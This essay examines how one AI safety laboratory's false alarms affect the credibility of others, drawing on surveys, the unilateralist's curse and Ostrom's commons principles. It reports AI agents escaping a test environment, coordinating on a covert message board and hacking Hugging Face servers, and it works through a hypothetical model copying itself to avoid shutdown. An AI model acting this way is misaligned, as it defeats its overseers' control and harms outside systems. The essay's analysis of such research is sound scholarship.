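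Surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, suggest that the collapse changed insiders' opinions of effective altruism much more than it could have changed the public's. Nearly a third of the effective altruists who responded afterwards said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, though most still trusted its organisations. People who had already left in disgust were less likely to answer, so the true loss of trust may have been greater. Only a few per cent of Americans knew what effective altruism was before the scandal, so the rest had no good opinion of it to lose, although some of them probably first heard of it in a report about fraud.

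Officials and journalists fall between these groups. A former Biden official told Politico, as quoted by Transformer, that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". The official also said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator. These remarks show that the movement has a poor reputation in some influential circles, but they don't show that FTX caused it.

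The harm to AI safety should also have been weaker than the harm to effective altruism, because observers had to make two inferences. In the earlier example, the aide gave even odds that laboratories A and B were alike, so B suffered half of A's loss of 0.36. Suppose she gives even odds that Bankman-Fried was typical of effective altruists, and even odds that effective altruists are typical of AI safety researchers. The researchers then suffer a quarter of the loss, or 0.09. If she sees them all as one group, they suffer the whole loss.

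These surveys measured trust in a movement and its leaders, not whether people believed AI safety research less. The exchange's collapse also cost some projects grants they had been counting on, but that loss was financial, and it would have happened even if the exchange had failed without fraud.

### Radical allies

An extreme ally might discredit moderates by association, or might make them look reasonable by comparison. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants supported a moderate group more after reading that another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group's description did not change, but participants saw the group as less radical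 by comparison and identified with it more. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

The moderates gained support in the experiments, whereas they should have lost some if extremists used up a common stock of support for the movement. Conduct that most people dislike can therefore help others in the same movement. But a participant may prefer the polite campaigners without thinking their claims any more likely to be true. The effect also came from tactics, so the experiments give no reason to expect that one researcher's exaggerated claims will make another's sober ones more believable.

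Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a twenty-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, he had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Many people on Reddit and Instagram cheered the attack, but PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

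The experiments are a poor guide to how the attack affected the field. Their participants read about two distinct groups, but the suspect was one man who had taken part in a campaign group's discussions. Someone who sees a single movement worried about AI has no second group to contrast him with and may think worse of the whole movement. The online comments don't help much either, because they come from people who chose to post, and those people were applauding an attack on a rich executive. Transformer compares the comments to the fan following of the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare in 2024. No pollster seems to have asked whether the attack changed anyone's opinion of AI safety researchers.

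AI safety organisations act as if violent language could hurt them. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told a podcast audience that people should respond to the AI race by setting fire to the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the danger.

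Transformer argues that AI safety needs a broad popular movement, partly because organising gives angry people an alternative to throwing bombs. It notes that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence against oil executives that one might expect. The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees about the movement because he considers experts' credibility one of the field's strongest assets and worries that a badly run popular campaign could ruin it. Neither side has data on how such campaigns affect that credibility.

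### After the break-ins of 2026

If false warnings lower credibility, accurate ones should raise it, and an incident in July 2026 tested this. Safety researchers had long warned that developers might lose control of capable AI systems. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

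The incident brought safety researchers both access and publicity. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that a team from two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined limited records at OpenAI for six days and found that about 1,200 agents had used a covert message board and 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic, whose models had also reached outside networks during tests, brought in METR researchers too. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face as early as May, and one of the two outside experts who assessed the evidence came from an AI safety group, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

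Companies and reporters treated members of the field as worth consulting, but that doesn't mean the field's standing had risen. A company in trouble has its own reasons for inviting outsiders in, and few people outside the field know how to investigate a swarm of AI agents.

Polls show that Americans share many of the field's worries. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development, while 13 per cent thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most people wanted AI slowed, very few wanted it stopped, and they tended not to trust the companies to manage it by themselves.

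Warnings that came true don't explain this, because the public was worried long before. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 per cent of American voters already wanted to slow AI down and that 86 per cent believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The drop from 72 to 55 per cent doesn't show that people have grown tired of warnings, because the think tank behind the 2023 survey favours caution and worded its questions differently.

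One question does allow a comparison over time. In October 2026, 62 per cent of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and threaten the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Another year of warnings had not worn the public out, as Roose's remark would suggest, but a spectacular confirmation had not persuaded many more people either.

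A confirmed warning may mainly support the claim that came true. In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Someone who read about Hugging Face could reasonably become surer of the hacking risk without changing her mind about extinction. We would need answers to the same questions from before July to tell whether that happened.

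President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", but he also announced an agreement in which six leading companies accepted voluntary safety principles, including work with independent auditors. The agreement has no stated penalty for a company that ignores it. It's unclear from Trump's words how likely he thinks the warnings are to be true, since he also argues that limits on AI would let China catch up.

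The reported results cover opinions of AI itself, the companies that build it, the administration and Congress, but not the credibility of AI safety researchers. A voter may fear AI because of her job, a film or a nearby data centre without ever having heard of METR. She could also believe every warning and still distrust the people who give them. No published survey of the public or of officials seems to track how far people believe the field's claims.

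Such a survey would be fairly easy to design. Pollsters could show people the same warning, attributed to an AI safety institute, a university or an AI company, and ask how likely it is to be true. To test for spillovers, they could first tell some respondents that another institute had raised a false alarm and tell others that it had given an accurate warning.

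## Norms and sanctions that follow from each model

No survey yet shows how much one institute's false alarm harms the others, but people in the field still have to respond to it. Suppose a laboratory announces that a new AI model tried to copy itself to another computer in 40 of 100 trials after learning that its operators were about to shut it down. Newspapers report that "AI safety researchers" have caught a model trying to escape. Four months later, another team repeats the experiment and sees the behaviour in only 2 of 100 trials. The two teams compare notes and trace the difference to an instruction to keep running no matter what, which the laboratory had never tried leaving out.

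The announcement did several kinds of harm. It misled the legislative aide, who may have acted on the false claim. Groups whose briefs she put aside that week lost her attention, and laboratories she considers similar lost some of her trust. Researchers who built on the result wasted months of work. If the laboratory belongs to an association that vouches for its members, the association's endorsement is now less credible.

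| Harm | Remedy | Effect on accurate work |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion: other briefs go unread | Rationing, fees or triage | Some of it goes unheard |
| Free-riding: the laboratory saves effort and others share the damage | Minimum standards | It takes more effort |
| Inference: observers think less of similar laboratories | Attribution, prompt correction, public disagreement, published error rates | Observers can recognise it more easily |
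| Misuse of a club's name | Entry rules and expulsion | Members gain, but careful outsiders may lose |
| Broken trust | Explicit promises about the use of information | Some results stay private |

### Limits on warnings

A limit on the number of warnings would help with the lost attention. Suppose ten laboratories each issue two warnings a year. If they agree to issue only one each, an official who reserves a fixed amount of time for the field can spend twice as long on each warning.

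The limit doesn't improve credibility, though. If the laboratories can't tell which of their warnings are wrong, about eight of the remaining ten will be accurate, so the official will still find that four in five hold up. The field will have withheld eight accurate warnings to prevent two false ones. A check that caught half of the false warnings would leave 18, of which 16 (89 per cent) would be accurate. A limit could even make the field less accurate, because each laboratory would probably keep its most dramatic warning, as it would have kept the escape result.

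The groups that lost an hour of the aide's attention would have lost it even if the escape result had been true. The laboratory therefore owes them nothing for that hour, unless it knew the result was weak.

Where attention really is short, someone has to choose among good pieces of work. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, plan a journal that treats reviewers' attention as the scarce resource. It would pay reviewers and publish their guide to each accepted paper, covering its audience, contribution and caveats, so that readers could quickly decide whether to read on.

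One commenter suggested that authors should put down a deposit, which the reviewers would keep if they rejected the paper as worthless. A deposit would mainly deter authors who expect to lose it, while a flat fee deters good and bad papers alike. This works only if reviewers can recognise worthless papers, and they would still have to spend some time on each one. Another commenter pointed to the physics journal *Quantum*, which charges about $700 but readily waives the fee. The commenter had the impression that poor submissions had not overrun the journal, because its editors reject them before they reach reviewers.

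### What a laboratory owes the others

A laboratory that announces its own mistake can spare similar laboratories much of the damage. In the earlier example, one false claim by laboratory A lowered the aide's belief that A is reliable from 0.80 to 0.44, and her belief that B is reliable from 0.80 to 0.62. Suppose she thinks a reliable laboratory would find and announce its own error 60 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one 10 per cent of the time.

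| | Belief in A | Belief in B |
|---|---|---|
| A announces its own error | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Somebody else exposes it | 0.26 | 0.53 |

B has done nothing in either case, so it has good reason to press A for a prompt correction. A also owes a correction to the aide and the newspapers' readers, and should issue it through the same channels that carried the original claim.

The correction should identify who made the mistake and what caused it. An aide who hears only that "a study" did not hold up may suspect every similar experiment. If she knows that one laboratory told its model to keep running at all costs, other laboratories can show her that they gave no such instruction.

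Public disagreement before the failure helps too. Suppose B doubted the escape result but kept quiet so that the field would look united. The aide may take B's silence for agreement and conclude that the two laboratories are of one type. Her belief in B then falls to 0.44 along with her belief in A. If B had published its doubts, the failure would have counted in its favour. Asking colleagues to keep criticism private to protect the commons can therefore spread the reputational damage from one laboratory to others.

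Officials would also learn less from a single failure if they already knew how often results fail. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* describes plans for a team that would repeat published experiments. The team would rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, consult its authors if something didn't work, and attach the authors' comment if the two sides still disagreed. It would treat its own replications as no more certain than the original papers, which is a good reason not to punish anyone as soon as a replication fails. In the escape example, the 2 in 100 figure became convincing only once the teams knew why their numbers differed.

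The team's founder expects most papers to hold up with at most minor problems. The founder cites a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training as an example of one that misled people, because its authors have acknowledged that parts of the original write-up were misleading.

The team intends to favour papers that are influential, that other research depends on and that look unlikely to replicate. This is a sensible way to catch serious errors early, but the failure rate among such papers would probably make the field look worse than it is. A published failure rate that officials could apply to the next paper they read would have to come from replicating a random sample.

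### Standards, membership and promises

The laboratory skipped 100 trials that would have left out the fatal sentence, and the rest of the field shared the damage. A minimum standard would have required those trials. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) proposes something similar for research on scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers don't share. It compares this research with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which caused great excitement but failed because the researchers were biased, worked without enough rigour and never settled what would count as evidence.

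*Lessons from a Chimp* recommends that researchers avoid repeating this by relying less on anecdotes, including control conditions, stating their theories clearly and not using unwarranted language about what a model wants or believes. The escape experiment had no control condition, and "trying to escape" is the kind of language the paper warns against. The paper also accepts that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful. A standard could allow early release as long as the laboratory labelled the result preliminary and said which checks it hadn't run.

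An association that vouches for the laboratory has to decide whether to expel it. Expulsion makes sense if the laboratory invented its data or knowingly broke the association's rules, but it would be a poor response to an honest mistake because it would give members a reason to hide their errors. Suppose a member finds an error in its own paper and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone else will. If it would be expelled whether it admitted the error or was caught, and would lose 25 from expulsion, it loses 25 by admitting the error and 7.5 on average by hiding it. If a member that comes forward loses only 5, while one that is caught still loses 25, it does better to admit the error.

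The threat of expulsion can still be useful. In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram describe the New York Clearing House Association, a group of commercial banks that encouraged its members to be prudent, which limited the spread of distrust during bank panics. They attribute its success partly to its powers to inspect, punish and exclude members. It also helped that the banks had cooperated before and belonged to a close-knit community that could watch its members. AI safety researchers have a somewhat similar community, but no body has those powers over the whole field.

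Trust is a separate issue. Suppose the company that built the model had given the laboratory early access in return for a week's notice of any results, and the laboratory went straight to the newspapers. The laboratory would have wronged the company even if the result had held up. The company could end the laboratory's access, and might become warier of other laboratories too. Those laboratories could protect themselves with written terms on what they may publish, when, and whether the company can object. Without such terms, people may disagree about whether anyone broke a promise, as they did over the departures from Epoch.

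### When the worst member sets the reputation

Winfree and McCluskey's apple buyers judged a region by its average apple, but observers may judge a group by its worst member. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (2014) studies European chlorine producers, which acted together to restore their reputation after critics called them unsafe. It argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, meaning that the weakest contribution determines how much everyone gets, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines whether the land behind it floods.

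Suppose nine laboratories do work of quality 0.9 and a tenth does work of quality 0.3. The average is 0.84, but a weak-link reputation would be 0.3. If each of the nine improved by 0.05, the average would rise to 0.885 and the weak-link reputation would not change. If the tenth improved to 0.6 instead, the average would rise only to 0.87, but the weak-link reputation would double.

The good laboratories may therefore gain more by helping the worst one than by improving their own work. Suppose improving the worst laboratory's work would cost it 12 and be worth 2 to each of the ten laboratories. It would not pay for this itself, but the other nine would gain 18 in total and could cover the cost. They might lend it an experienced engineer or rerun its experiments before publication.

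Rivals may find this hard to arrange. Yue and Ingram describe how some Californian clothing firms tried to form an alliance against sweatshops after a scandal in 1995. Their competitors suspected that the alliance was just another way of competing, and the efforts failed.

Help is also useless if the worst laboratory doesn't want to improve. The others then have to isolate it by showing observers how they differ from it and refusing to publicise its work. That protects them only if observers are attentive enough to notice the difference.

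A weak-link reputation also suffers as the field grows, even if newcomers are as careful as everyone else. If each laboratory independently has a 2 per cent chance of a scandal in a given year, the chance of at least one scandal is 18 per cent with ten laboratories and 64 per cent with fifty. This is the closest that credibility comes to the case of the eleventh fishing boat, but lowering each laboratory's risk to 0.4 per cent would bring the chance with fifty laboratories back to 18 per cent without silencing anyone.

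Real reputations are probably somewhere between the average and the minimum. Yue and Ingram cite psychological research finding that people overweight extreme and memorable acts when they judge a group. They also report that an index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25 per cent after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. But papers related to a retracted one lost no citations on average when the retraction was due to an honest mistake, so not every failure lowers a whole group's reputation to the level of its worst member. Helping or isolating the worst member matters most when that member's failures are memorable.

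### The unilateralist's curse

People who all want to do good can still harm a field by acting on their own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step that affects everyone. The members estimate its value independently, and some estimates are too high. The most optimistic member decides the matter, because the step happens as soon as one person takes it. If each member has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* members takes it is

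*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose four laboratories each discover the same way of disabling an AI model's safeguards. Publishing the method would help people repair the flaw but also help criminals exploit it. Suppose the true value of publication is −1, and each laboratory's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each laboratory then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking publication would do good. If laboratories that think so publish, the chance that at least one of the four does is 50 per cent. With ten laboratories, it is 82 per cent.

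Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone. A laboratory's decision to publish matters only if the other three decide against it, so it should ask what publication is worth if three careful colleagues have seen the same method and stayed silent. In their model, where the value of such a step averages zero and varies as much as the errors in estimating it, two laboratories should each publish only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. With four laboratories, the threshold rises to 1.

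The group could also vote. The table compares these rules for a method worth −1 and for one worth +1.

| Rule for four laboratories | Chance that the harmful method gets out | Chance that the useful method gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes if its estimate is above 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Each publishes if its estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| Three of the four must agree | 1% | 88% |
| All four must agree | Under 0.1% | 50% |

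The last row shows the curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic laboratory decides. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem arises wherever one member can block a step, as in the United Nations Security Council. If a single accusation of depleting the commons can stop a publication, the field is using this rule and will lose half of its useful results.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to laws and customs that discourage acting alone, holding a majority vote, or, where people can't communicate, acting only if they think a majority would approve. Members can still disagree as long as they "comply in action, defy in thought." In 1974, for example, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference the following February could agree on guidelines. The EA Forum's page on the unilateralist's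 curse lists group decisions, consultation and a norm of deference as ways to avoid it.

The argument applies much better to the safeguard method than to the escape result. Only one laboratory had the escape result, so no colleagues had examined it and decided against publishing. A correction could also undo much of the damage from the escape result, whereas nobody can take back a published method. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups.

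### Conformity and unearned reputations

A norm of deference is harmful if people already defer too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that they do, because dissenters face social pressure, loyalty to friends, and the loss of funding or promotion. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak.

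They reply that he might have won a vote that included outsiders, and that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the rest. They also suspect that scientists are now less reluctant to defy their peers than before the Enlightenment, which would make the curse more dangerous today. So the disagreement is largely about how much pressure to conform a particular group faces.

A majority is also less reliable if its members don't think independently. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," and imagines a population in which 90 per cent take their opinions from the same guru. If three of the four laboratories follow one senior researcher's advice, the harmful method gets out 16 per cent of the time under the three-of-four rule, instead of 1 per cent, because that researcher's estimate alone decides the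 vote. A vote is therefore of little use unless the voters feel free to disagree.

*What just happened?*, a post by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, suggests that AI safety researchers have deferred too much. It argues that work presented as making AI safe did a lot to make it more capable, and that extreme fear of criticising powerful people kept the field from stopping this. While writing it, the author discovered that he had once voted against a post on the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. This is one insider's account, and some of the researchers it criticises have defended their work, but it shows how wanting to protect a relationship the field valued could discourage criticism.

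Talk of a commons can also hide what people are arguing about, as it seems to have done in the dispute over Epoch. Critics should therefore complain of damage to the commons only if they would still object had the same conduct served a cause they support.

A field may also have a better reputation than it deserves. If officials believe that 80 per cent of its claims are right and the true figure is 60, a critic who reveals this lowers every member's credibility, including that of careful laboratories. But the officials are better informed, and the field was not entitled to the extra trust. *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* argues that managing public relations is likely to lead people into harmful and confused actions, but that guarding a reputation by sticking to fixed standards is generally fine. The laboratory in the escape example would guard its reputation by publishing the failed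 replication, though a press officer might advise it to say nothing.

*What just happened?* proposes relying on individuals instead of a central judge, because its author thinks no existing institution is reliable enough to be one. It proposes that people state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and then admit it when those beliefs prove false or explain why their reasons have changed. Others can take this into account when choosing whom to fund or work for. The author prefers personal statements to joint ones, which he thinks let everyone avoid responsibility.

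The leader of the escape experiment could have written beforehand, "If this behaviour disappears when we change the instructions, I will withdraw the claim." A colleague could then hold her to it without proving that she had harmed a commons. The post contains a correction of this kind. Its author had claimed that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how AI improves with scale, but retracted the claim in the text after seeing more evidence.

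Without a central judge, though, these norms depend on people criticising those who might employ or fund them, which the author says the field was afraid to do. The norms also do little to reward people who hold back. One commenter recalled that in early 2023 his research group thought of several ways to make language models more capable and deliberately published none of them. The group later struggled to keep its staff and raise money, and he concluded that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." Funders could give such a group some credit if it deposited a dated, confidential description of what it had withheld, which a reviewer could check later.

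## Ostrom's design principles applied to a research field

Nobody in AI safety keeps track of who shows restraint, so funders may never hear about a research group that holds back a dangerous result. Fishing villages and irrigation communities have tracked their members' restraint for generations without a central judge. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by Elinor Ostrom, describes eight design principles that the lasting ones shared. Overfishing depletes fish stocks, but accurate research doesn't seem to deplete credibility, so each principle needs checking before a research field adopts it.

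### Eight principles and 77 cases

Ostrom first hoped to find specific rules that successful communities shared, but she recalls in her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, that she gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. She and her colleagues found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about where, when or how users may harvest it. So she looked for broader regularities that long-lived systems had and failed ones lacked. According to the National Research Council's *Designing the Microbial Research Commons* (2011), she drew on 86 case studies. She later thought "best practices" might have been a clearer name than "design principles", since the fishers and farmers she studied had no such principles in mind.

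*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) scored 91 later studies from 1 to 5 on their support for the principles. The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so most of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

They also coded 77 cases from these studies, noting whether each principle held and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. They split three of the principles in two for this purpose. Many case descriptions were incomplete, so the totals differ.

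| Principle | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2B. Users' benefits match their contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
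| 4A. Somebody monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Government respects users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Each principle was associated with better outcomes for communities, although the result for nested layers narrowly missed the usual significance threshold. These counts can't show that the principles caused the success. In one study that Cox and colleagues cite, Indian forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble.

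Cox and colleagues proposed keeping the splits in principles 1 and 2. Their final version divided principle 4 differently, into monitoring the users and monitoring the resource. Ostrom adopted all three changes.

Every case concerned a natural resource, and Cox and colleagues expect public goods to need different arrangements from common-pool resources, and pollution to need different arrangements from overuse. Other researchers have still applied the principles to goods that aren't depleted by use. Linåker and Runeson (2022), in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, apply them to open data, which anyone can copy but someone has to supply and maintain. *Design Principles for Creating the Open Scholarly Commons from Elinor Ostrom* (2018) looks for lessons for scholarship, but acknowledges that the scholarly commons differs in important ways from the commons Ostrom studied.

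### Boundaries

A fishing village needs to know who may fish and where its waters end. In one study that Cox and colleagues quote, the villagers limited the catch mainly by keeping outsiders away. This makes sense because every extra boat takes fish that the others could have caught. A careful new AI safety laboratory takes no credibility from existing ones, so they don't have that reason to keep it out.

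The others couldn't keep it out anyway, because outsiders decide for themselves who belongs to the field. But a public list of laboratories that meet a standard would help the legislative aide tell them apart. *Polycentric structure and informal norms* suggests that research can go well without firmer boundaries than this. It describes science's rules for entry and exclusion as "lax and unclear", yet counts science among the most successful human endeavours. But science can find the truth even while individual scientists suffer for other scientists' mistakes.

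The boundary principle fits attention much better. If an official reserves 150 minutes a week for AI safety, the groups that brief her have a definite amount of time to share and could agree on whose turn it is. They would still need her help to exclude a group that ignored the agreement.

### Rules that fit, and a say in making them

A fishery might close while the fish spawn, but a closure copied from waters with a different spawning season would not protect the spawning fish. Badly fitting rules can also lose people's support. The municipality of Dhulikhel in Nepal banned all harvesting of forest products, although villagers had traditionally collected leaf litter for their animals and fallen twigs for firewood. Compliance was very low, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

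In AI safety, a rule that requires control trials suits an experiment but makes no sense for a forecast. Requiring every laboratory to wait three months before publishing might be wise for a method of disabling safeguards, but it would needlessly delay most other results. Fitting rules to the type of work is worthwhile whether or not anyone is depleting a shared resource.

The other half of this principle is that people should contribute in proportion to what they receive. Farmers who share an irrigation system in the Andean community of Huaynacotas maintain it in proportion to the land they irrigate. Similarly, laboratories could review papers in proportion to how many they submit. Unlike rules about how much each member may take, rules about upkeep don't require subtractability, because somebody has to review papers and pay for replications even if reading the papers doesn't use them up.

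Under Ostrom's third principle, most of the people affected by a rule have a say in changing it. A crew that works a reef every day knows things about it that a ministry doesn't. Ostrom and her colleagues tested the value of discussion in a laboratory game in which eight people invested tokens in a shared pool. The group would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total. Theory predicted that self-interested players would invest 64, and the participants invested even more. They did much better when they could talk face to face, although nothing bound them to keep their promises.

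Letting them fine one another, at some expense to themselves, worked less well, because they imposed so many fines that much of the gain was lost. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90 per cent of the maximum. In a related experiment in Colombia, villagers under a rule imposed by the experimenters, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection, took more from a shared forest than villagers who had no rule but could talk. Talking also helps in experiments on public goods, so this principle doesn't depend on subtractability.

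AI safety laboratories would probably follow a standard more willingly if they had helped to write it, but they might write a lenient one. A village that sets its fishing limits too high will eventually run short of fish, whereas laboratories with a weak standard may look respectable for years while officials rely on bad results. Officials and other readers should also have a say, since the standard is supposed to protect them.

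### Monitoring

Fishery monitors weigh catches and inspect nets, and under the amended principle they also estimate how many fish remain. In a comparison of four American oyster fisheries, the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable.

AI safety claims are easier to observe than fish catches because the people who make them want an audience, but it can take years to find out whether a claim is true. Delay weakens any penalty. Suppose a laboratory would lose 25 units if a forecast proved careless, but nobody could tell for nine years. If the laboratory discounts future losses by 10% a year, that penalty deters it only as much as an immediate loss of about 9.7 units. Monitors would do better to check things they can see immediately, such as whether the laboratory ran control trials, whether its graphs match its data and whether its forecast includes a date and a probability.

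People who share a resource can sometimes monitor each other with little effort. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water. Similarly, when laboratories publish the code for their experiments, people who reuse it may notice mistakes.

Monitoring doesn't require subtractability, but subtractability affects what monitors should count. Fishery monitors need to count even honest catches, because these can add up to overfishing. In research, there is no reason to count sound papers unless the concern is how much of reviewers' or officials' time they take up. Monitoring the field's credibility with officials would mean regularly asking them how likely they think its claims are to be true, which no published survey seems to do.

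The table shows a difference between monitors who answered to the users and monitors who did not. In Nepal's Jylachitti forest, households paid two guards and supervised them. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and users had no control over them. By the end of the study, people there were taking too much timber.

This part of the principle applies poorly to credibility. Villagers want honest guards because they lose if the trees disappear. Laboratories benefit when officials *believe* their work is sound, and a monitor who overlooks errors can help maintain that belief. Yue and Ingram point out that clean water or a fishery can hardly improve unless people change what they do, while perceptions of an industry can improve even when its conduct has not. Research monitors should therefore answer to the people who rely on the research at least as much as to those who produce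 it.

### Sanctions and disputes

With graduated sanctions, a fisher who breaks a rule might get a warning the first time, a fine the second and a ban only after repeated offences. Similarly, a laboratory that overstates a result could have to correct it the first time, submit its next paper to an outside replication the second, and leave the association if it continues.

Graduated sanctions suit research because a single error is weak evidence of carelessness. As a hypothetical example, careful laboratories might make a serious error in 5 per cent of their papers and careless ones in 30 per cent.

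| Rule | Careful laboratories expelled within ten papers | Careless laboratories expelled within ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion after one serious error | 40% | 97% |
| Expulsion after three | 1% | 62% |

The lenient rule lets some careless laboratories stay longer, but it spares nearly all the careful ones. This advantage does not depend on depletion. The sanctions do have to be enforced, though. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, had graduated penalties in their rules, but only one enforced them strictly, and only that one managed its forest well.

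Some critics of this principle argue that close communities don't need sanctions. Cox and colleagues quote a study of water management in Zimbabwe in which people preferred to negotiate a consensus. Researchers who know one another may also settle more by conversation than by penalties, but the aide will learn nothing from conversations held in private.

One of Ostrom's principles is that people who share a resource need a quick, local way to settle disputes, such as fishing crews' quarrels over tangled nets. Cox and colleagues justify this principle by saying that conflict over an exhaustible resource is inevitable. Researchers quarrel just as readily over who damaged whose reputation, so they need a way to settle disputes even if nobody has used anything up. The argument over the departures from Epoch took place largely in online comments, and nobody was in a position to hear from the people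 who had confided in Epoch's staff. A small panel from uninvolved organisations could have asked those people in private whether anyone had broken a promise, although it couldn't have settled whether speeding up AI is wrong.

### Permission to organise, and layers

Ostrom's seventh principle is that governments leave users free to make their own rules. A village's fishing rules are useless if the government sells licences to outsiders who can ignore them. Researchers can already agree on standards for experiments without anyone's permission. Competing companies have less freedom because, as Yue and Ingram note, modern antitrust laws prevent an industry body from directly controlling and punishing its members. An agreement among AI companies to shun a careless rival could raise antitrust problems.

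One solution is for the industry to write the rules and the government to enforce them. Yue and Ingram describe this arrangement in American nuclear power, where a trade association sponsors standards and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces them. Neither government permission for an industry to write its own rules nor this kind of partnership depends on whether the good is subtractable.

Ostrom's last principle is that a commons belonging to a larger system should be governed in layers. The fishers of one bay can manage its shellfish, but they need an agreement with other ports about fish that migrate along the coast. In AI safety, each laboratory could check its own experiments, researchers who test models for scheming could agree on control trials, and a wider body could handle disputes between groups. These layers make sense even without subtractability, because a failure can harm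 reputations at several levels. A specialist may blame a false result on one laboratory's method, while a newspaper reader may blame the whole field.

Layers of governance work only if they fit together. *The Failure of Private Regulation* (Yue, Luo and Ingram, 2013) counts at least seven certification programmes for coffee, eleven for flowers and more than thirty for forest products. With so many programmes, a firm can look for the least demanding one, and its customers may not know the difference.

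### The New York Clearing House

Bankers in nineteenth-century Manhattan used many of these principles to protect a shared reputation. Fifty-two banks founded the New York Clearing House Association in 1853 to save labour in settling cheques with one another. They soon found that it could also help in a panic. Depositors couldn't judge a bank's health, so when one bank failed, they rushed to withdraw their money from others. Even a sound bank could then fail if it had to sell its assets cheaply to pay them.

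During a panic, the association issued loan certificates to members that were short of cash, which they could use to settle with other members while keeping their cash for depositors. Borrowers paid 6 to 10 per cent interest to the banks that lent, which encouraged lending and discouraged unnecessary borrowing. An earlier arrangement, in which members pooled their reserves, had been unpopular because cautious banks got nothing for contributing while reckless ones could take bigger risks.

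In return, members had to hold high cash reserves and report their financial condition every week. The association could audit their books at any time, such as after a rumour. It suspended or expelled banks that refused to share the burden in a crisis. There were only 50 or 60 members, and they understood one another's business well enough to notice trouble.

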